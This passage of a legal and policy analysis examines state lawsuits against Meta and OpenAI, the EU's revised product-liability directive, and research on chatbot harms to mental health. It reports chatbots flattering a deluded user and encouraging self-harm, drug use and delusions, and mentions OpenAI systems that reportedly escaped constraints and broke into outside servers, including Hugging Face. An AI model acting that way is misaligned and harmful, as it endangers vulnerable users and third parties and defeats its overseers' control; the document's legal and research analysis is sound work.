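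Meta also wanted the states to produce surveys showing how consumers understood its statements. Gonzalez Rogers thought the meaning of "I disagree with calling our products addictive" was plain enough without a survey. On materiality, she accepted for trial an expert's opinion that people rely heavily on what technology companies tell them about safety because they can't easily check it.

She gave much less space to the unfairness claims, which an earlier ruling had limited to filters that alter a user's appearance, tools for restricting time, and Instagram's multiple-accounts function. She found enough evidence of harm in the expert opinions and in Meta's files, including a document in which some of the time tools were described as "proof points" that did little to change behavior. But she did not weigh the features' benefits or ask whether teenagers could have avoided the injury, so the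 order is a better guide to deception than to unfairness.

The states also sought disgorgement, an order to hand over profits from unlawful conduct. Their expert calculated the advertising profits from users who, as teenagers, had averaged more than half an hour a day on Meta's platforms, with separate totals for heavier use. The calculation did not require counting injured children. Meta objected that the teenagers might have used the apps just as much without the disputed conduct. This objection is serious, but the case settled before a court decided it.

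### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains four counts under the state's consumer-protection act and six others, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

Florida's deception count challenges OpenAI's assurances that its products are safe and reliable. OpenAI has told the public that safety is "core to our mission" and that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." Altman compared GPT-5 to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida also objects to advertisements that encourage people to use ChatGPT for their health or a family business without disclosing that it makes mistakes. The state's strongest challenge is probably to the claim about teenagers, because parents might rely on it and researchers can test it. The mission statement may be too vague, since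 courts often dismiss such statements as puffery, although Gonzalez Rogers refused to judge Meta's statements one by one.

Some of the studies that Florida cites fit a deception claim well. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and reported that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested several chatbots with invented teenagers and found that 90 percent of the time they supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month. Neither study shows injury to a real child, but both bear on whether ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe "by default". Clark's figure covers several chatbots, so Florida will need the results for ChatGPT alone.

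The same studies are weaker evidence of unfairness, because they don't show how often real teenagers have such conversations or what happens to them afterward. Florida cites a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialized less. But lonely people may choose to use it more. In a Florida Atlantic University survey, 15 percent of teenagers who used chatbots said one had encouraged them toward risky behavior or self-harm. That suggests a widespread problem, though the figure isn't specific to ChatGPT and doesn't count injuries.

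Florida's lawyers selected their evidence much as Brandeis did. They write that "Every investigation into adolescent use of ChatGPT leads to the same result," which closely resembles Justice Brewer's remark that the reports in Muller all agreed.

The complaint also describes individual cases, including Adam Raine's death and the shooting at Florida State University. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax. Allan Brooks spent weeks believing that he had made a great mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI safety researcher who read his logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86 percent of their exchanges. It had also told him that he needed a paid subscription to continue his work, and he bought one. Consumer law covers money lost to a false statement, though the subscription was a tiny part of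 what Brooks suffered.

Florida's complaint alleges unfairness under two tests. Under an older state test, a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious. A judge who uses that test can rely partly on moral judgment and may need less numerical evidence. The complaint also alleges each element of the modern FTC test, but three parts of that argument look open to challenge.

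- **Avoidable injury.** Florida argues that users can't avoid the danger because OpenAI doesn't tell them about it. OpenAI can point to the notice in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes. That notice would hardly prepare a parent for a chatbot that encourages self-harm.
- **Injury to consumers.** The people shot at Florida State were not using ChatGPT, so OpenAI may argue that they don't count as injured consumers. The negligence and nuisance claims fit them better.
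- **Benefits.** Florida asserts that the harms outweigh the benefits of ChatGPT as a whole, which is hard to prove for a product with so many satisfied users. It would be easier to show that the lack of a reliable age check does more harm than good.

The state wants permanent orders against misrepresentation and unlawful collection of children's data, as well as damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Under the Florida statute, a violation counts as willful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 20,000 children under 13, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

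A warning from the states may help prove what OpenAI should have known. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes an August 2025 letter in which 44 attorneys general told OpenAI and other AI companies to stop hurting children. The letter is relevant only to what OpenAI did after receiving it, so it doesn't help with the death of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025.

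### The fight over Florida's case

OpenAI tried to keep Florida's suit away from a state jury (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*), but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had prepared for this by disclaiming any federal claim. Even its count about children's data uses the federal children's privacy law only as a standard for what is unfair under Florida law.

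On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. The order would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The attorney general argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The state relies on incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints, hacked into outside servers and got into government websites (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

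Those incidents support the request for outside guardrails, but they don't show that ChatGPT injures teenagers, so Florida needs other evidence for the ban on minors. A judge may also wonder why misleading advertisements justify an order about how OpenAI develops its models. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

### Eight more states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14. The same outside lawyers helped bring the suits, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The main charge is again that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. The states say that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through its nonprofit status, a broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for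 its app. The harms they cite include suicide, violence and bad tax advice.

The complaints also cover AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. In July 2026 an OpenAI model or agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, and asked it to preserve all its documents about the intrusion. Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A consumer-protection statute does not easily apply to a break-in at another company, unless the states can show that OpenAI misled its users about how well it controls such systems.

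OpenAI has publicly responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August. These changes may reduce future harm and weaken the case for a broad injunction. They don't settle whether earlier claims were true, and the states may cite them as proof that OpenAI could have acted sooner.

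In private suits over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Neither argument addresses a deception claim. Florida's consumer statute covers services as well as goods, so a court doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. A free-speech defense is also weaker against a deception claim, because the dispute is over OpenAI's own advertising and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. That defense becomes much stronger if a state claims instead that what ChatGPT wrote to a user was unfair.

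In *Retention of Special Counsel* (April 29, 2026), the Iowa Attorney General's office asked for permission to hire a law firm to investigate OpenAI and recommended a contingent fee, under which a firm normally gets paid only if the client recovers money. This arrangement lets a small office take on a rich company, but it also gives the investigators a financial reason to find harm, so a careful judge will want to see how they chose their evidence.

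### The FTC's inquiry and federal pressure on the states

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement and how they enforce age limits. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand such information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

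The answers could provide data that most outside research lacks, such as how many children use each chatbot. But these studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff published their report in September 2024.

States have brought much of the public enforcement. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January under state consumer-protection and data-protection laws, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). In June, a coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, and the company told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

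The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court. It also directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. An executive order can't by itself invalidate a state statute, and this one called for federal legislation that would leave state child-safety laws in place.

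The suits against OpenAI are less exposed to federal intervention than a new AI law would be, because they rest mostly on general statutes that apply to every business. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) makes the same point about Florida's suit: "No law has an AI exemption." Party ties may also protect the suits, since Republicans hold the attorney general's office in Florida and in seven of the eight other states. Congress could still pass a law that overrides some of these claims.

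### Writing a rule

An agency that writes a rule doesn't have to prove that anyone has broken the law. It usually publishes a proposal, collects public comments, answers the important ones and explains its decision. If a company sues, judges review the record the agency had before it. Under the usual federal standard, they strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence.

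Some statutes instead require "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. A compilation in Brandeis's style suits this setting well because an agency can combine published studies, complaints, incident reports and company figures without tracing any one user's injury.

An agency can also act on incomplete evidence. In FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project (2021), critics argued that the Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its media ownership rules with poor data on how this would affect ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the change. It noted that the agency had asked for better studies and received little, and that the law doesn't generally require agencies to commission their own. Researchers who support or oppose a chatbot rule therefore have good reason to file their data during the comment period.

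A one-sided compilation is riskier here than it was for Brandeis, because companies will submit the studies it leaves out and the agency must respond to them. The FTC faces additional requirements when it writes rules about unfair or deceptive practices. It needs reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, which a few severe cases would not establish, and it may have to let opponents cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. Judges also decide for themselves whether a statute gives an agency the power it claims, and evidence of harm cannot substitute for that authority.

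A court may strike down a rule even when the evidence of harm is overwhelming. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, whose link to cancer was beyond serious dispute. In Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA (1991), a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not given less burdensome alternatives the consideration its statute required. Under a similar statute, an agency that wanted to keep children off companion chatbots would also need evidence on whether age checks or time limits would protect them nearly as well.

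## How does European law divide the burden of proof?

Under a 1985 directive, the European Union makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but claimants must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. (A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own statutes.) The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive. Claimants must still prove all three, but courts can now make companies disclose evidence and, in some situations, must presume a defect or a causal link unless the company disproves it.

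### What the new directive covers

The new rules apply to products that companies put on the EU market from December 9, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which had left products launched on the 9th under neither the old law nor the new one.

Products launched earlier stay under the 1985 directive. This is awkward for chatbots because a company may replace the model behind an app several times a year. An updated product generally counts as new only if the update changes what it does in a way the company's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger or creates a different one. Someone injured in 2027 by a chatbot launched in 2025 may therefore have to argue about its update history before anything else.

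The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals, which explain the articles and guide judges in reading them, include AI systems that run in the cloud but exclude "information", such as the content of an e-book. A company could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information, much as Character Technologies argued about ideas and expression in the Garcia case. Another recital helps the claimant by making a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" liable for the resulting harm.

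The directive covers death, physical injury, "medically recognised damage to psychological health", and some losses of property and data. Delusions that need treatment would qualify, but loneliness without a diagnosis probably would not. It doesn't cover discrimination alone, so a European job applicant in Derek Mobley's position would have to rely on a different law.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and Austria looks certain to be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on December 4 that public consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on November 12 and that the government had not sent parliament a bill. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so Austrians may have to rely for a while on judges reading the old statute as generously as its wording allows.

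### Getting evidence from the company

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The company must then hand over relevant evidence and may have to compile a new document from its records. For example, a court could order a table of complaints about delusions for each version of a chatbot.

This disclosure is narrower than American discovery. Courts must limit it to what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider trade secrets. The recitals also protect confidential communications with lawyers. A similar protection kept Workday's bias tests from the plaintiffs in Mobley's suit. The company can ask for evidence too, such as the claimant's full chat history.

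Published research may be most valuable at the start of a lawsuit, because claimants need a plausible case before they see the company's files.

### What courts must presume

Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product is defective in any of three situations.

- **Refusal to disclose.** The company fails to hand over relevant evidence that it had to disclose.
- **A broken safety rule.** The product violates a mandatory requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred.
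- **Obvious malfunction.** The product plainly fails in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

The presumption from a broken rule helps only if a relevant rule is in force. The EU's AI Act is the obvious source of such rules, but *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a 2026 amendment delayed the dates when its requirements for high-risk systems take effect. Many companion chatbots also may not count as high-risk.

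If a claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect", the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. According to the recitals, judges should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases.

If a case is so technically or scientifically complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is "likely". The recitals mention machine learning as an example of such complexity. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists but doesn't have to prove it or explain how the AI system works.

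"Likely" has no numerical definition. The recitals contrast it with the usual national standard, which "often calls for a high degree of probability". American plaintiffs usually need only a preponderance of the evidence, so in some countries the relaxed European standard may only match the American one.

### A chatbot injury under these rules

Suppose a woman in Lyon starts using a companion chatbot launched in February 2027. She tells it that her neighbors are sending her coded messages. For three months the chatbot agrees and helps her decode them, until she has to go to a psychiatric hospital.

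| Step | What she must show | Where population research would help |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | A recognized illness and its costs | Very little, except in estimating her future care |
| Disclosure | That her claim is plausible | Studies that link similar chatbots to delusions, alongside her own chat log |
| Defect | That the chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect | Data on how often users with delusions get such replies, though repeated tests of the chatbot may be better |
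| Causation, by the ordinary presumption | That her illness is typical of this defect | Comparisons between users and similar non-users, or between versions with and without the defect |
| Causation, if proof is excessively difficult | That the defect is a likely cause of her illness | The same comparisons, combined with her medical history |

She will probably find the defect hardest to prove. The chatbot did not obviously malfunction, since its designers may have intended it to agree with users. Releasing a more skeptical version in June would not by itself make the February version defective. But a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes won't make a defective product safe, and judges must consider foreseeable misuse, including by children.

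An earlier judgment might help her, because the recitals allow a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot gets the same model, so if one claimant proves a defect, thousands of others might not have to. But this recital mainly concerns especially dangerous products, such as life-sustaining medical devices, so a judge might not apply it to a chatbot.

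The company can rebut every presumption. It might use her log to show that the delusion came first, or present a study in which users became deluded no more often than similar non-users. It could also seek to reduce her damages by arguing that she was partly at fault, although it is hard to see how falling ill could count as fault.

The manufacturer also has a defense if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the company knew. If the manufacturer keeps updating the product, that period continues after launch. A good study published in March 2027 could therefore defeat the defense for an injury that May. Member states may abolish this defense for particular kinds of product.

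### The vaccine case

European courts had to decide how to handle inconclusive research long before chatbots. A Frenchman known as Mr. W received three injections of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. His first symptoms of multiple sclerosis appeared that August. He sued the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, in 2006 and died in 2011.

French courts disagreed about his case for years. A court in Nanterre ruled for him and his family. An appeals court in Versailles accepted that the vaccine had caused his illness but found no defect. After France's highest civil court set that decision aside, an appeals court in Paris rejected causation as well. It noted that no scientific consensus supported a link, that health authorities had rejected the association, and that nobody knew what causes multiple sclerosis.

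The highest court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a judge could find for the family anyway. The Court answered in *Arrêt de la Cour (deuxième chambre)* (2017) that national courts may rely on "serious, specific and consistent evidence", as its English press release, *Where there is a lack of scientific consensus* (2017), translates the phrase. It reasoned that if courts accepted only conclusive proof from medical research, nobody could win while the research remained unsettled, and the directive would fail to protect people. It said three facts together might be enough: the illness soon followed the vaccination, the patient had no personal or family history of it, and a significant number of cases like his had been reported.

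The Court also set limits. A judge must find that the defect is the most plausible explanation after considering the manufacturer's evidence, including any scientific evidence against a link. No legislature or court may draw up a list of facts that automatically proves causation, even if the manufacturer can rebut that proof. French judges had repeatedly reached opposite results on very similar facts, so a fixed list would have made their decisions more predictable.

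The three facts are weaker evidence than they seem. The Paris court had cited studies in which 92 to 95 percent of people with multiple sclerosis had no family history of it. Even if all vaccine-induced cases occurred in people without a family history, the lack of one would raise the odds that the vaccine was to blame by less than 9 percent. The disease also probably starts months or years before the first symptoms, which makes the timing less suspicious.

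Counts of reported cases can also mislead when the product is a chatbot. In a hypothetical example, 100 million people start using a new chatbot, and 2 in every 10,000 people develop psychosis each year whether they use it or not. About 1,700 users would become ill within a month of starting, by coincidence. Their lawyers could truthfully describe a significant number of similar cases.

Such claims remained hard to win after the ruling. Four months later, the Cour de cassation (2017), the French court that had asked the question, decided the case of a nurse who had received thirteen injections because her body wasn't producing antibodies. An earlier decision had settled that the vaccines caused her multiple sclerosis, and a lower court had awarded her €332,718. She still lost, because she had not proved that the vaccines were defective. The court reasoned that the number of injections concerned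 how the vaccine was used, and that uncertainty about its safety did not prove a defect. A chatbot user could likewise convince a court that the chatbot caused an injury and still lose for failing to prove that it was defective.

The new directive partly supersedes the Sanofi Pasteur ruling. The Court was interpreting the 1985 directive, which contained no presumptions, and lawmakers have now added some. Member states still can't create their own presumptions, because they may not depart from the directive's level of protection. Judges can probably still accept circumstantial evidence from claimants who don't qualify for a presumption.

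### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It argued that the complexity and opacity of AI could make it too difficult or expensive for victims to identify who was responsible and prove their case.

This directive would have let both individuals and businesses claim for any damage that national law recognizes, including privacy violations. EUbusiness explains that victims would have had to show that someone broke a duty relevant to the harm and that a causal link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely. The court could then have presumed causation. According to cep, a German think tank, claimants would have had to make every proportionate attempt to get the evidence themselves before a court ordered disclosure.

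The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. When the European Parliament debated AI on October 22, 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments, saying they were reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

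Socialist and Green members want the proposal revived. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues that its fines punish companies without compensating anyone. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes and said everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swede, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones.

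The charger is a poor example because the revised product directive already covers consumers injured by defective AI products. The woman in Lyon would have gained little from a second law that required her to prove fault. Supporters of a second law have a stronger argument about victims the directive doesn't cover. It compensates only people, so it would not cover Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, likewise says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments. A model still in testing may not be on the market, which would also put it outside the directive.

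### Are the presumptions too generous?

A court that presumes causation will sometimes make a company pay for an illness it didn't cause. Suppose courts presumed causation for every user who had a crisis in the earlier example, where the chatbot had a relative risk of 1.5. The company would pay for three times as many crises as the chatbot added. Under the doubling rule, it would pay for none. The directive's presumptions shift some of the cost of this uncertainty from patients to companies, which can at least insure against it and study the problem.

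The company is also in the best position to rebut a mistaken presumption, because it has the logs and can compare the claimant with thousands of similar users. Rebuttal will be harder for a company that has never looked for the harm, which gives it a reason to do the research.

Scientists objected to the Sanofi Pasteur ruling on more basic grounds. Jonathan Ball, a virologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, did not find the evidence of a link with multiple sclerosis "particularly compelling", and another scientist said that only a controlled trial would allow conclusions. A legal finding against a useful vaccine may also frighten people away from it. Some lawyers defend the ruling, including Wnukiewicz-Kozłowska and Drozdowska in *Causal Effect Relationship in Medical Cases*. The Court's best answer to the scientists is that a judge can't postpone a case until the research is finished.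 That answer is much more persuasive when researchers have barely studied the question, as with a new chatbot, than when they have studied it carefully and found no link.

Companies might also respond by withdrawing useful products. A chatbot maker that must compensate users it harms, but gets no credit in court for helping others, may stop its chatbot from talking to anyone who seems unwell. The directive does not list a product's benefits among the factors for judging whether it is defective, though judges must consider all the circumstances. In the nurse's case, the French appeals court weighed her high risk of catching hepatitis at work against the small risk of multiple sclerosis.

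EU lawmakers predicted the opposite effect. They wrote in the recitals that clearer liability rules would encourage people to adopt new technologies, including AI, but cited no data. The Commission must report by December 9, 2030 on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can get insurance.

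## What does research on harm from AI chatbots show so far?

Both the woman in Lyon and a plaintiff in San Francisco would need an expert to tell the court what researchers know about chatbots and mental illness. There is now plenty of research, but much of it isn't about the injuries in the lawsuits. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles found through a search of five databases. Thirty-two are general discussions without new data. Another 36 deal with emotional dependence, and only seven deal with delusions or psychosis, the subject of several suits against OpenAI.

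A careful expert would start with randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the chatbot.

### Trials that give people a chatbot

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the first large trial, the four-week study that Florida cites in its complaint. The trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by voice, and to talk about personal or other subjects. Neither assignment significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people or dependence on the chatbot. Florida relies instead on the finding that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse results, which is no stronger evidence than an ordinary survey would provide. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people lonelier.

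In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The two groups ended up with similar loneliness, social health and relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

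This trial would help a defense lawyer, but with only about 90 people in each group, it could easily have missed a small effect. People paid to chat with Replika may also react differently from lonely people who seek it out. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships, but the trial's main measure counted helpful and harmful impacts alike, so this isn't evidence of harm.

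*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which tested a design feature. The researchers altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions, ranging from one with cold, formal replies to one with warm replies that invited friendship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 percent finished.

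People who used the warmer versions became more attached. Their sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version. Warmth had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. It improved people's mood just after a conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month.

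This is close to the experiment Kara Bagot could not name in the social media cases, one in which two groups see the same content with different features. Here both the topic and the model's warmth were assigned at random, so an expert could testify about warmth without guessing how much of the effect came from the topic.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for a pattern they associate with dependency, in which people want the chatbot more while liking it less. About 23 percent of participants showed it. The researchers estimated one extra case for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm version instead of political conversations with a cold one. These figures imply relative risks of roughly 1.2 and 1.5, below the doubling of risk that some courts look for. The pattern is also a trend in survey ratings, not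 a diagnosis.

One result could mislead a jury because it looks like evidence of harm. People who discussed their feelings with the AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. But the people who discussed their feelings did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, while the people who discussed politics did better than that group. This second comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the separate group, but it suggests that talking about feelings failed to help rather than caused harm.

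The main weakness for a plaintiff is that ten minutes a day for a month is far less than the ten months of intimate conversation Megan Garcia described in her complaint. The participants were also ordinary adults whose welfare the researchers monitored.

### Flattery as a design defect

Plaintiffs say flattery is one of ChatGPT's defective features. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested flattery on 1,364 Americans. For three weeks, most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. The rest had no chatbot.

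People who used the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others as those who used the neutral one, but were less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so another team should repeat the result before anyone relies on it heavily. In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether one agreeable conversation makes people blame others more in a conflict, and found that it doesn't.

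A plaintiff could present the neutral version as a safer alternative design, since it ran on the same instructions about tone and format. The company would point to a separate study by the same team, in which 500 people tried all three styles without labels and 54.6 percent chose the agreeable one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while participants who preferred the challenging version were more likely to say it gave objective advice. A jury would have to decide whether the agreeable version's appeal counts as a benefit or as part of the defect.

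### Trials that take the chatbot away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT daily. Between May and July 2026, they had about half give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often, but their mood and broader wellbeing did not change. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again.

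This trial is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use makes people a little lonelier, but a defense lawyer could challenge it on several grounds. In the one-day group, 26 percent dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the others less than $6. Everyone knew which group they were in. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect three times as large, and they changed their main statistical method after registering the trial, though they report that a version of the original method gave similar results.

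The likely explanation also creates a legal problem. About 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, and without it, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. If chatbots make people lonelier because they are useful, a plaintiff would find it hard to describe a safer design that would still be a good assistant. The number of minutes people spent with AI each day also made no difference to the result, so a plaintiff can't use it to argue that heavier use does more harm.

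### Evidence of benefit

Courts that weigh a design's risks against its benefits need studies of both, as do agencies that apply the unfairness test. Several experiments have found short-term benefits.

- **Loneliness.** *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that over a week of daily sessions, people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot than before. The daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring.
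- **Happiness.** *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compares three five-minute chatbot conversations with journaling on the same kinds of topics. The people who talked to the chatbot felt better, but the researchers measured only how they felt at the time.
- **Heartbreak.** In the trial behind *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), one session with a chatbot that helps people question their beliefs reduced distress after a breakup, with the main measurement a week later. The comparison group only answered questionnaires, so an hour with a diary might have worked as well.

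*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, rates the evidence for chatbots that deliver structured therapy as stronger than the evidence for companion chatbots. It reports that dependence and the loss of human contact have been documented in some groups of users, but that their effect on the population hasn't been measured. A company that sells a general chatbot shouldn't get credit for what a therapy program achieves.

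The short-term benefits are consistent with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people also felt better after a warm conversation but felt no better at the end of the month.

### Surveys that follow users over time

Surveys can cover a year or more, which no trial in this field has yet done, but they can't rule out that unhappy people use chatbots more. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tries to separate the effect of chatbot use on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on chatbot use. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

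Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. They call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. An expert who told a jury only about the first measure should be challenged on cross-examination for omitting the second.

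Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, the app in the Garcia case, for an average of twelve months. Heavier use at the start had no direct link to wellbeing a year later. It had a small indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used the app heavily at the end of the year had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person.

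The study ran for a year, but its measures of current use, time with other people and final wellbeing all come from the second survey, so Zhang and colleagues can't tell which changed first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered that survey, and the heaviest users at the start were less likely to do so. All the participants were adults, while most of the alarm about Character.AI concerns children.

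Survey results also conflict for isolated people, who might have the most to gain or lose. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who turn to companions for emotional support. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and that the difference was larger among people with fewer human connections. Among the users, though, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. Differences in age, culture, product or the kinds of people who take up companions in each place might explain the conflicting results.

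### What psychiatric records show about delusions

The evidence on delusions comes mainly from patients rather than trials. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. PsyPost reports that they found such mentions for 126 patients and judged that 38 of them had suffered potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions (11 patients).

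*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of notes on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers selected patients with a psychotic disorder and sorted them by what their notes recorded about AI. In 28 cases, or 0.013 percent of all the patients, chatbot use appeared to have made psychosis worse. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI with no record that they used a chatbot, and 17 had used one harmlessly, for example to find recipes.

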